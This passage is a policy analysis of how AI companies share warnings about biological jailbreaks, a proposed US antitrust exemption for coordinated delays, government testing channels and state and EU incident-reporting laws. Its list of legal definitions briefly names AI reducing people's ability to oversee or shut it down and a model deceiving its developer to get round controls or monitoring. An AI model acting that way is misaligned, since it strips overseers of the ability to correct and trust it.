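The companies have asked for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, and some critics suspect that they want to use safety to escape competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration has described it as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. But someone can reject this exemption and still want the companies to warn one another about jailbreaks.

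Distillation is the best evidence that antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating. The companies share a strong interest in stopping it, so rivalry alone should not have kept them from discussing countermeasures. Fear of an antitrust suit is a better explanation, especially since the most effective countermeasures are also the most likely to prompt one.

Antitrust law is probably less of an obstacle to sharing biological jailbreaks. The legal risk is low, and the Forum says that its members have exchanged jailbreaks for more than a year without a change in the law. If they share less than they should, the more likely reasons are unrelated to antitrust law, such as the work of preparing a warning, the fear of leaks and the wish to keep an advantage. Clear federal guidance on jailbreaks would help show whether antitrust concerns also limit sharing. A sharp rise in sharing afterwards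 would indicate that they had, but outsiders could see the rise only if the Forum published the number of warnings.

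## The proposed antitrust exemption for sharing AI threat information

Congress is considering a bill that would protect AI companies more than federal guidance could. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law: exchanging information about six serious risks from AI, including help with biological weapons, and agreeing to delay or limit a model because of such a risk. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee as S. 5105, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, sponsored it in the House. Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December.

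The sponsors have presented the bill mainly as a defence against distillation by Chinese companies. A one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, cites roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Chinese labs used to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. It does not mention biological weapons, and its list of what companies could do omits the coordinated delays.

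### The six covered risks

Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a covered risk is the potential for AI to do at least one of these things:

- Seriously threaten national security because China, Russia, North Korea or Iran has stolen, distilled, weaponised, trained, developed or deployed it.
- Substantially help someone develop or use a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, or a weapon for offensive cyberattacks.
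- Disrupt critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, badly enough to affect security or public health.
- Substantially reduce people's ability to oversee it, control it or shut it down.
- Improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
- Be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above, or that benefits one of the four countries.

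Because the bill uses the word "potential", companies could compare the results of biology tests on their models without showing that anyone had misused a model. They would not need to show that the model was dangerous either, since the permitted purposes include testing and evaluating a risk. But the bill does not define "substantially", so lawyers might disagree about a model that helps a novice only slightly more than a search engine does.

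The bill is broader in one respect than the public wording of the 2025 agreement. Someone who uses a legitimate account to ask for help with a pathogen, without trying to trick the model, may not count as a threat under the agreement. Under the bill, a company could probably warn its rivals about that customer, because it would be investigating its model's potential to help with a biological weapon. The bill would not change the agreement, so the Forum's members would have to amend it or send the warning some other way. They would still have to obey privacy law.

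The bill does not name the Forum. In *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, however, Rep. George Whitesides' office lists the Forum among the bodies through which companies could use the exemption.

### Two permissions with different conditions

The first permission covers exchanges of information or assistance. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a company could send its rivals a jailbreak, lend them a biological test or help them run it. The second permission covers agreements to delay or limit a model. It would change the law much more, because a court may currently treat such an agreement as illegal in itself.

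| | Exchanging information or assistance | Coordinating a delay or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Exclusively to study or reduce a covered risk | Exclusively to reduce a covered risk |
| Good faith | Companies must prove it | Companies must prove it |
| Notice to the Justice Department | None | In writing, before the delay or limit begins |
| Conduct the bill expressly rules out | Price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts, and exchanging price or cost information | None listed |
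| Public access | No notice exists | Notice exempt from public-records requests |

Although the bill requires an "exclusive" purpose, it allows other purposes if they make up no more than an "insubstantial part" of what the companies do. It gives no percentage. An exchange probably still qualifies if safety staff spend an hour comparing virology scores and a minute complaining about a rival's advertising, but probably not if they spend half the hour discussing which customers want the new model.

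A company that receives information must use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. A recipient that doesn't meet this condition loses its protection, but the sender apparently keeps its own. The Forum's nine permitted uses already set similar limits on use, so its members might need few new rules.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company raises it after being sued. The company must then persuade the court that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the exemption requires. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop cooperation that violates antitrust law. The court could do so despite the exemption if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their cooperation was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

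Unlike the 2015 cybersecurity law, the bill does not expressly bar companies from exchanging customer lists or plans for future competition. This makes sense for biology, because a useful warning may have to identify a suspicious customer or reveal that a more capable model is coming. But the bill does less than the 2015 law to stop companies from exchanging launch plans.

It is not always clear which permission would apply. If several companies agree that their models will refuse the same virology questions, they have shared information but also limited how people can use their models, so they would probably have to notify the Justice Department. A promise to ban a named customer is harder to classify. It looks like a boycott, which the first permission rules out, but the companies might argue that it is a limit on use, which the second covers.

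### Two companies find the same capability

Suppose Company A is testing a model it plans to release in March. With the safeguards switched off, the model guides novices through a step they usually fail when growing a virus. Company A asks Company B, which plans an April release, whether it has seen anything similar, and it has.

The companies' biosafety staff compare success rates, tasks and the methods they used to get the strongest performance from each model. The bill's first permission covers this exchange, and the companies do not have to tell the government about it. The staff may also have to mention release dates, since a problem in a model due out next month is urgent. The bill does not expressly forbid sharing them, but a company that used its rival's date to plan its own launch would lose the exemption.

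The comparison shows that neither company's classifiers reliably block the dangerous questions, so the two companies agree to postpone both releases by 90 days while they build better ones. The delay requires the second permission, so they must first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for the delay.

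Motive would be the hardest to prove. Suppose Company B was already behind schedule and could not have launched before July. It gives up nothing by waiting, while its rival loses three months of sales. A subscriber who sued would look for internal messages welcoming that result. Because each company has to prove its own good faith, Company A might keep its protection even if Company B lost its own, but the bill does not settle this.

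The exemption would lower the cost of this legal risk without removing it. In the earlier example of an illegal delay, the companies owed $360 million. If their lawyers put the chance of losing at 60% under current law and 10% under the bill, the expected damages fall from

0.60 × $360 million = $216 million

to

0.10 × $360 million = $36 million.

The probabilities are invented. A company that expected to lose $50 million in sales from the delay might accept the second figure but not the first.

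The bill has no explicit test of whether a delay is longer or broader than necessary. Under the ordinary rule of reason, a plaintiff could argue that the companies should have released their models on time with the riskiest biology answers switched off. Under the bill, that argument would matter mainly as evidence that the companies had another motive. Once the companies had proved their purpose, the Attorney General could not stop the delay just because customers were losing too much. The Attorney General would have to make an argument about risk, for instance that the delay was driving customers to a developer with weaker safeguards.

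The Justice Department could use the notice only to seek a court order. Read literally, this restriction would prevent antitrust officials from passing a notice about a biological threat to the government's biosecurity experts, who could better judge whether the danger was real. The companies could still tell those experts themselves.

The two companies could not make a third developer wait, and their delay would achieve much less if that developer had the same capability and released on schedule. They would also need a separate defence in the European Union. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, noted that a company seeking an antitrust waiver in the US would have no one to ask for one in Europe.

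### From the June amendment to the defence bill

Latta had proposed a similar exemption a month before the bill appeared. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June, would have added the exemption to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so members often try to attach proposals that might not pass on their own.

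Latta's June version gave the antitrust agencies more power. Companies had to notify both the Attorney General and the FTC of a delay, and the exemption did not apply if either determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill leaves out the FTC and has the companies prove their case to a court. It also expressly lets them "enter into agreements" to delay a model, whereas the June text protected exchanges of information or assistance for coordinating a delay. Biological and other weapons came first in the June list of risks but second in the July list, behind foreign theft and distillation.

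Reports conflict on what happened to the exemption in the defence bill. On 16 September, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the bill by Banks and Schiff had gone into the defence legislation. The next day, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, but "sought" in the headline suggests that they had since lost it.

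Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed a defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. The legislation was still pending on 17 November, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass it without provisions that might hurt the AI chip industry. No later public account seems to show whether either version still includes the antitrust exemption.

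### How the slowdown debate changed the politics

In September, the bill became linked to a much larger request. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

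The reaction from Republicans was mostly hostile. Godoy described the FTC chairman's criticism on 15 September as the first public sign of the administration's view. The same day, Senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley rejected antitrust exemptions for talks about AI safety, according to a Politico report reproduced in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026). Cruz called the AI executives' position "lunacy", and Hawley said "Absolutely not". Neither senator mentioned the bill by Schiff and Banks in the remarks that Politico quoted, but they were speaking at a hearing of the Judiciary Committee, which is responsible for the bill.

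OpenAI said it would not wait for Congress. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. According to Kitson, Lehane said that collective safety was more important than getting an exemption and compared the work to safety cooperation in aviation. His statement weakens the claim that the companies cannot cooperate without a new law. It is less useful as evidence about biological threats, because Kitson's account does not describe what the companies shared.

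On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act on AI before the November elections, although a few senators were still trying.

The "moat-digging" criticism that Law360 reported in October concerned the broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown that AI companies had requested from Congress and federal regulators. The administration supports some cooperation, and in April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, as Just Security points out. A bill with only the first permission would fit that promise and would probably meet less resistance. The second permission is harder to separate from the slowdown request, since it would let companies slow down together if they could connect the slowdown to a covered risk.

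By November, Anthropic's chief executive was emphasising regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. If a law set the conditions for releasing a dangerous model, companies would have less need to agree among themselves to delay it.

### The case for the exemption

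The bill's supporters include several business groups and groups concerned about AI catastrophes, such as Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Google is the only Forum member on the list of endorsers from Rep. George Whitesides's office.

Two of the bill's leading advocates had a part in drafting it. They make the fullest public case for it in a Just Security article, and disclose at the end that their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, gave the sponsors' offices input on the text. They know the text well, but their confidence in its safeguards is not independent evidence that the safeguards would work.

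The first argument for the exemption is that a researcher who found a dangerous flaw could contact a rival within hours instead of waiting months for a government opinion. The gain may be small for an ordinary biological jailbreak, because the legal risk of sharing it is already low. It would be larger for information about an unreleased model's abilities, which companies have more reason to treat as commercially sensitive, and for small developers that lack experienced antitrust lawyers.

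The second argument for the exemption is that it would give companies more legal certainty. Just Security acknowledges that the 2015 cybersecurity law may not have changed much about what companies could legally do, but says it made the law far clearer. The AI bill would probably clarify less, because companies would have to prove their purpose after sharing information. Their lawyers would still want a say in who joined a call and what records were kept. An approved procedure could speed up this review for routine warnings, and the Forum already has something similar.

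The third argument, protection from private lawsuits, is the best reason to prefer a law to guidance, because guidance cannot provide that protection. The bill covers state antitrust laws as well as federal ones because it uses the 2015 law's definition of antitrust laws.

Public statements can be enough to start a case. Four consumers sued in September, and *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that their complaint rests on what the companies had said publicly. This includes Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The bill would protect a coordinated slowdown only if the companies had notified the Justice Department first.

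The second permission could also give the government more time to test models. A 2026 executive order called for a voluntary 30-day review before release, although earlier reports had suggested 90 days. Just Security argues that several companies might be willing to allow more time but fear losing customers to rivals that do not. With the exemption, they could all agree to wait. The extra time would be especially useful for biology, because the laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks, which would fit into a 90-day review but not a 30-day one.

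In the sponsors' announcement, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI said that companies protected from legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If they still shared little about biological threats after the bill passed, they could not convincingly cite antitrust law as the reason.

### The main objections

Critics fear that companies would use safety as a pretext for forming a cartel. One antitrust expert told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber had asked its contributors about coordinated slowdowns, so their answers bear mainly on the second permission. Just Security replies that the burden of proof, the internal controls and the possibility of a court order make abuse "highly unlikely". That is convincing for warnings about jailbreaks, which give companies little opportunity to raise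 prices, but less convincing for delays, because the companies hold most of the evidence about their motives. The burden of proof would help only after someone had found out about the agreement and sued.

Another contributor to the Chamber's survey preferred guidance because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it, whereas an exemption might outlast the technology it was written for. The bill has no expiry date. Congress could add one, but temporary protection creates uncertainty, as the repeated lapses of the 2015 law show.

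The exemption could also entrench the largest companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leader has an interest in an agreement that keeps its rivals from catching up. Just Security answers that smaller developers could use the exemption too. The effect on them depends largely on what the companies agree to do. If two leaders postpone their models for 90 days, smaller rivals gain time. But if the leaders agree that nobody in their group will release a model without an expensive biological trial, and large customers come to expect one from every developer, a start-up may not be able to afford it. The bill could protect either agreement if the companies proved that it had the purpose the bill requires.

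The last major objection is secrecy. Customers would have no right to see the notice of a delay, so they might never learn why a product was late or that its maker had an agreement with a competitor. The bill's supporters can reasonably reply that a notice describing a specific biological capability would be an information hazard. But the bill would prevent the Justice Department from releasing a notice even with the dangerous details removed, which is more secrecy than the hazard justifies. The department might still be able to publish the number of notices it received each year, since a total would not reveal their contents. It could not count exchanges of information this way, because companies would not have to report them.

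## Extending the channel to other developers and governments

A biological warning can help many organisations that the 2025 agreement leaves out. Suppose a member of the Forum learns that a customer used a jailbreak to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The plan relies on a specialised protein-design model and on DNA from a commercial supplier. The other five members can block the jailbreak, but models from developers outside the Forum may have the same flaw, and the DNA supplier is better placed than any developer to stop the order.

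### Developers outside the Forum

SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok models, is the most obvious developer missing from the channel. It had adopted the name SpaceX Super Intelligence by October 2026, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026). It could act on information about the jailbreak in all the ways a member could, including searching its records for the same customer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points out that a developer can also use news of another company's risks to revise its own safety policies.

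In the earlier calculation, the chance that every firm had fixed a shared flaw within a week fell from 74% to 15% when an unwarned seventh firm, such as SpaceXAI, was included. If a warning raised the seventh firm's chance of fixing the flaw to 95%, the chance that all seven had fixed it would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Warning one more firm would raise the assumed chance of a leak only from about 5% to 6%. SpaceXAI would learn something about its rivals' safeguards, but the six members already accept that risk with one another.

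Smaller developers are harder to include because there are many of them. Pipeline's *NVIDIA Launches Nemotron Coalition* names several working together on an open model, including Mistral AI, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Some small companies have few security staff, so they may be slower to act on a warning and more likely to leak it.

A developer that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can use a warning mainly before release. It could test its next model for the dangerous skill and remove the training data that contributes to it. After release, a patch protects only people who install it, and an attacker can keep the old copy or train the safeguards away. News of a jailbreak is therefore less useful to such a developer than news of an unexpected capability, but members have more reason to keep news of a capability confidential.

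Some of these companies have turned to other groups. In July, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* that more than 30 had joined the alliance. Three of the Forum's members are absent from it, so a security warning may have to pass between two industry groups to reach everyone whose systems share the same flaw.

Chinese laboratories could also use a warning to block a jailbreak or delay a dangerous release. This would benefit people outside China, since anyone can download many of these laboratories' models. But American companies accuse some of the laboratories of distilling American models, and a detailed warning could help a rival copy a safeguard or help a weapons programme find a useful capability. Chinese models also fall outside the voluntary US scheme for testing models before release, according to AskFuzz's *US spares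 Chinese AI models from safety testing framework*.

Governments may be better placed than companies to pass on a limited warning, such as news that a type of safeguard has failed. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, named dialogue with China as a priority.

### Biology companies and health agencies

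Makers of specialised biology models usually have no use for a jailbreak written in English, because their models work with genetic or protein sequences. But they could use a warning that agents were learning to operate their software for a dangerous purpose. A company that runs its model on its own servers could then check for similar requests and restrict access, but a university group that has published its model could do much less. Telling either of them which tool an attacker found useful would create an attention hazard, especially in a field where researchers normally publish their methods.

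Many gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, check orders against databases of dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. In the invented case, an AI developer sees only the plan and the DNA supplier sees only the order. A warning that describes the sequence could help the supplier recognise an order that its software would miss, but it would also reveal part of the recipe. A warning that names the customer could harm an innocent scientist.

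Microsoft, a Forum member, has already shared sensitive findings with this industry. Its researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them, and worked privately with synthesis companies on a fix before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. Panjabi lists an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence among three events that should trigger predetermined action, and wants wider screening by DNA suppliers. A Senate bill on the subject did not advance between January and October 2026.

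Public health agencies can look for an outbreak and prepare for one, though they cannot fix a model or stop an order. Panjabi describes a case from 2023, when H5N1 influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from previous years and found no unusual rise, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president. An agency that knew which virus an attacker had asked about could make a similar check. But many false alarms would waste its time, and news of an unconfirmed threat could frighten the public.

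These recipients need different information. A developer needs the prompt, a DNA supplier needs the sequence or the customer's details, and a health agency may need only the name of the virus and some idea of how serious the threat is. Splitting the warning this way would keep any one recipient from having the whole plan.

The 2025 agreement was not designed to extend the channel in this way, since it covers matters unique to frontier AI. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has separate parts on general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis in its chapter on prevention. Warnings may have to pass among all four fields.

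### Joining the Forum or only its channel

A developer can gain access to the channel by joining the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

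A developer does not need a leading model to meet the Frontier Model Forum's technical requirement. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model released in December 2026 would have to beat only those in wide use since December 2025 or earlier. If leading Chinese models are four to six months behind, as Meserole testified, some would probably meet this requirement. The cost, the safety requirements and the need for members' approval may be greater obstacles.

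In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced plans to test voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". This could bring in developers that do not want to pay for membership or cannot meet all the conditions. But members might resent sharing with a company that had done less safety work, and might trust it less with a dangerous finding. The Forum has not said who would be eligible or whether participants would have to contribute warnings of their own.

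No company outside the Frontier Model Forum is publicly known to have joined the exchange. In May, the Forum still described it as a pilot among its six members and described expansion to other developers and governments as future work. The Forum's information-sharing page, updated after that, mentions only the members' agreement. A company could have joined privately since then, but the Forum has reason to announce an expansion it had promised.

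The safest way to start would be to send a newcomer only jailbreaks that all six members have already blocked. A leak would then do little harm to the members' models, and the members could see how quickly the newcomer acted. But the newcomer would remain exposed to each jailbreak while it waited for all six to block it, so this would work better as a trial than as a permanent rule.

### Separate channels to the US government

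Individual companies also share information with the US government, chiefly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests advanced models. The government made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to The AI Track's *Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI Join US Government AI Model Testing*, and CAISI signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. SpaceXAI therefore has a channel to the government even though it is outside the Forum.

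Under the May agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says the agreements also support testing in classified environments and sharing information so that companies can voluntarily improve their products. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

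Each of these channels connects one company with the government. If CAISI finds a biological flaw in Company A's model, it can tell Company A. Company B learns about it only if CAISI tests for the same flaw or passes on the warning, and public descriptions of the agreements mention no duty to do so. In the Forum's channel, Company A can tell five other developers at once.

Government officials can do things that rival developers cannot, such as comparing findings from several companies, bringing in weapons experts and alerting other agencies. A company that has found a jailbreak would usually do better to warn other developers first, because they can fix their models. But if it has evidence of an actual attack, it needs the government's help, since safety staff at rival firms can do little about it.

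The newest government arrangements concentrate on cybersecurity. In July 2026, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share software vulnerabilities found by AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The government is also developing a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" in a voluntary early-access scheme. The benchmark will measure cyber capabilities, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* Unless officials add a biological test, the scheme could miss a model with dangerous biological capabilities but unremarkable cyber capabilities.

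### Legal obstacles

When companies share a biological warning with the government, rather than only with one another, it becomes subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The law exempts classified information and confidential commercial information, so an agency could probably withhold most of the warning. But a requester can sue, and the agency then usually has to describe what it is withholding. A description that names a model and a virus could itself create an attention hazard. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered.

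Export controls can affect exchanges with governments, outside companies and fellow members. US rules restrict the transfer of certain technical knowledge, including some knowledge about producing dangerous pathogens. Sending it to a colleague in London can count as an export, and so can showing it to a foreign citizen in California. AI companies employ many foreign citizens, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Published information is generally exempt, so sharing a finding confidentially may carry more legal risk than sharing one that is already public.

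Sending a jailbreak prompt without the model's answer also reduces this risk, but it does not help when the recipient needs the dangerous finding itself. Hersman (2026) warns in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the threat of civil and criminal penalties can make it safer for a company to stay silent.

Classification limits what the government can share with developers. Intelligence agencies may know which groups want a biological weapon and where their work has stalled, but they cannot share this with company staff who lack security clearances. Clearances take a long time to get and normally go only to US citizens. An agency can prepare a summary with a lower classification, but if it leaves out the technical details, engineers may not know what to block.

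### Hersman's AI threat fusion centre

In July 2026, Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at GovAI and former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed a fusion centre for AI companies and the government. Fusion centres combine information from different organisations so that analysts can see patterns that no single organisation would notice. Hersman's would provide a permanent, classified channel, starting with biological risk.

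Hersman argues that the government's focus on cyberattacks leaves it poorly prepared for biological threats. Cyberattacks are common, and companies have established ways to report them. Attempts to use AI for biological weapons are rare and can involve the same work as legitimate research, and the most useful evidence about attackers is highly classified. Companies and officials may therefore disagree about how dangerous a worrying model is. Hersman points to the government's order of 12 June 2026 that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic said a narrow jailbreak had triggered the order, and the two sides had to improvise.

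The centre's participants would be the leading AI companies, CAISI, intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency, and other national security bodies. The companies and the government would jointly govern it. It would coordinate with the Forum, and allied governments could connect to it later through their own institutions. The table lists the main information that would flow each way.

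| From companies to the government | From the government to companies |
|---|---|
| Patterns of suspicious behaviour | Intelligence about who wants such weapons and how they work |
| High-risk prompts and the model's outputs | Assessments that combine company findings with intelligence |
| Findings about dangerous capabilities | Findings from classified tests of their models |
| Questions about information hazards | Advice on whether releasing dual-use data is safe |
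| Evidence of foreign targeting or misuse | Warnings in a crisis |

An invented case shows why combining the two sides' information could help. A company sees several accounts asking about an unusual laboratory method and thinks there is a 10% chance that they belong to a weapons programme. Intelligence analysts know of a programme that is stuck at exactly this step. Suppose such a match is 50 times as likely if the accounts belong to a weapons programme as if they do not. The probability then rises to

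(0.10 × 50) / (0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.85

or 85%. Neither side could have reached that figure alone.

The government would next want to know who owned the accounts. Hersman's proposal would keep identifiable user logs and proprietary information out of the centre, and would separate the centre from law enforcement. Officials would presumably have to request the names through another legal route. These limits would protect innocent users but slow the response when the suspicion was correct.

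Hersman expects only a small group of experts to have permanent clearances. Other company staff could see a particular secret once, when needed, or receive versions with a lower classification. The centre's rules could clarify who may receive controlled information, although Hersman concedes that some export rules may need new legislation. The government does not appear to have created the centre, but the government's AI task force used its first meeting in October to commission a report on risks that include biosecurity (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

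### A new centre or stronger existing channels

Six weeks before Hersman's article, Meserole had given Congress the opposite advice. Meserole wanted policymakers to strengthen the Forum's channel, the companies' links with CAISI and established cybersecurity groups "rather than creating entirely new channels". People in these channels already trust one another, so improving them should be faster than building a new institution. Meserole also wanted channels to carry fewer, more useful warnings, and a new centre could add duplicate warnings.

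Meserole's own testimony gives a reason to doubt this. According to it, recent advances in AI's cyber abilities followed a predictable trend yet caught policymakers off guard. If the existing channels had worked well, officials should have been less surprised. The think tank CNAS (2025) had already called the status quo insufficient and described the government as playing catch-up. The Forum also has an interest in remaining the main industry channel, and its plans to include governments were still at an early stage in May.

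CAISI's May agreements already allow classified testing, which weakens the case for a new centre. Hersman says that existing bodies lack the classified systems and highly cleared staff that the work requires, but Congress might fill part of that gap by giving CAISI more secure facilities and cleared staff. That would probably be quicker than setting up a new centre, though CAISI is a standards and testing body and might struggle to get the most sensitive intelligence.

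Staffing would be difficult in either case. Hersman suggests that companies and the government share costs and rotate experts. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that the federal programme that lets agencies share the cost of outside staff excludes for-profit companies, including AI developers. Agencies can hire company experts as consultants, but not for work that regular employees already do.

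Trust may be an even greater problem. Hersman wants a firm barrier between what companies share and any punishment, but the June order showed that a company can lose its product over a jailbreak, at least for a few weeks. Emil Michael, a senior defence official on the AI task force, has since vowed to use export controls and other powers against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has also urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents. A company lawyer would want that protection in law before sending the government evidence of a weakness.

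Hersman's plan would also leave out many organisations that could act on a biological warning. It allows for more companies and agencies to join later, but gives no specific role to DNA suppliers or public health agencies. Foreign developers would have little access to a centre built around US clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* focuses more on defenders, and asks Congress for a system that gives them as much time as possible before a dangerous capability becomes public.

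The two positions overlap. Hersman wants the centre to fill gaps and support existing bodies, and Meserole mainly objects to building new institutions when existing ones could do the work. Hersman's proposed crisis exercises could help settle whether the centre is needed. Officials and companies could send a fictional biological warning through existing channels and see where it stopped. If lawyers held it back, clearer guidance of the kind Meserole requested might be enough. If it stopped because intelligence analysts could not tell the companies what they knew, the government would have a stronger reason to build the centre.

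## What private sharing means for accountability

A company that sends a warning through the Frontier Model Forum's channel tells its rivals about a danger. Whether a public authority also learns of it depends mainly on reporting laws, which the Forum wants to keep separate from its channel. The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, which follows a defined event and runs one way, usually because a law requires it. In slides for a government workshop two days later, the Forum wrote that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

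The brief leaves near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) mainly to voluntary channels, and it advises designing those channels so that they don't accidentally trigger a duty to report. Regulators would therefore be sure to hear about a disaster, but they would hear about a near miss, or about early red-team results, only if a developer chose to tell them.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

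California's law took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. All of these companies must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of the following:

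- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

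Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The listed routes to such harm include expert-level help with a biological weapon. Information that people can find in much the same form without an AI model does not count.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definitions. The final version became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so developers have no duties under it yet. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and that law starts in 2027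 too.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds detailed deadlines. The duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could start fining companies for breaches in August 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show that it complies with the Act another way.

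| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
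| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline in the code |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests | Confidentiality rules apply |
| Yearly anonymised totals | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | None required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

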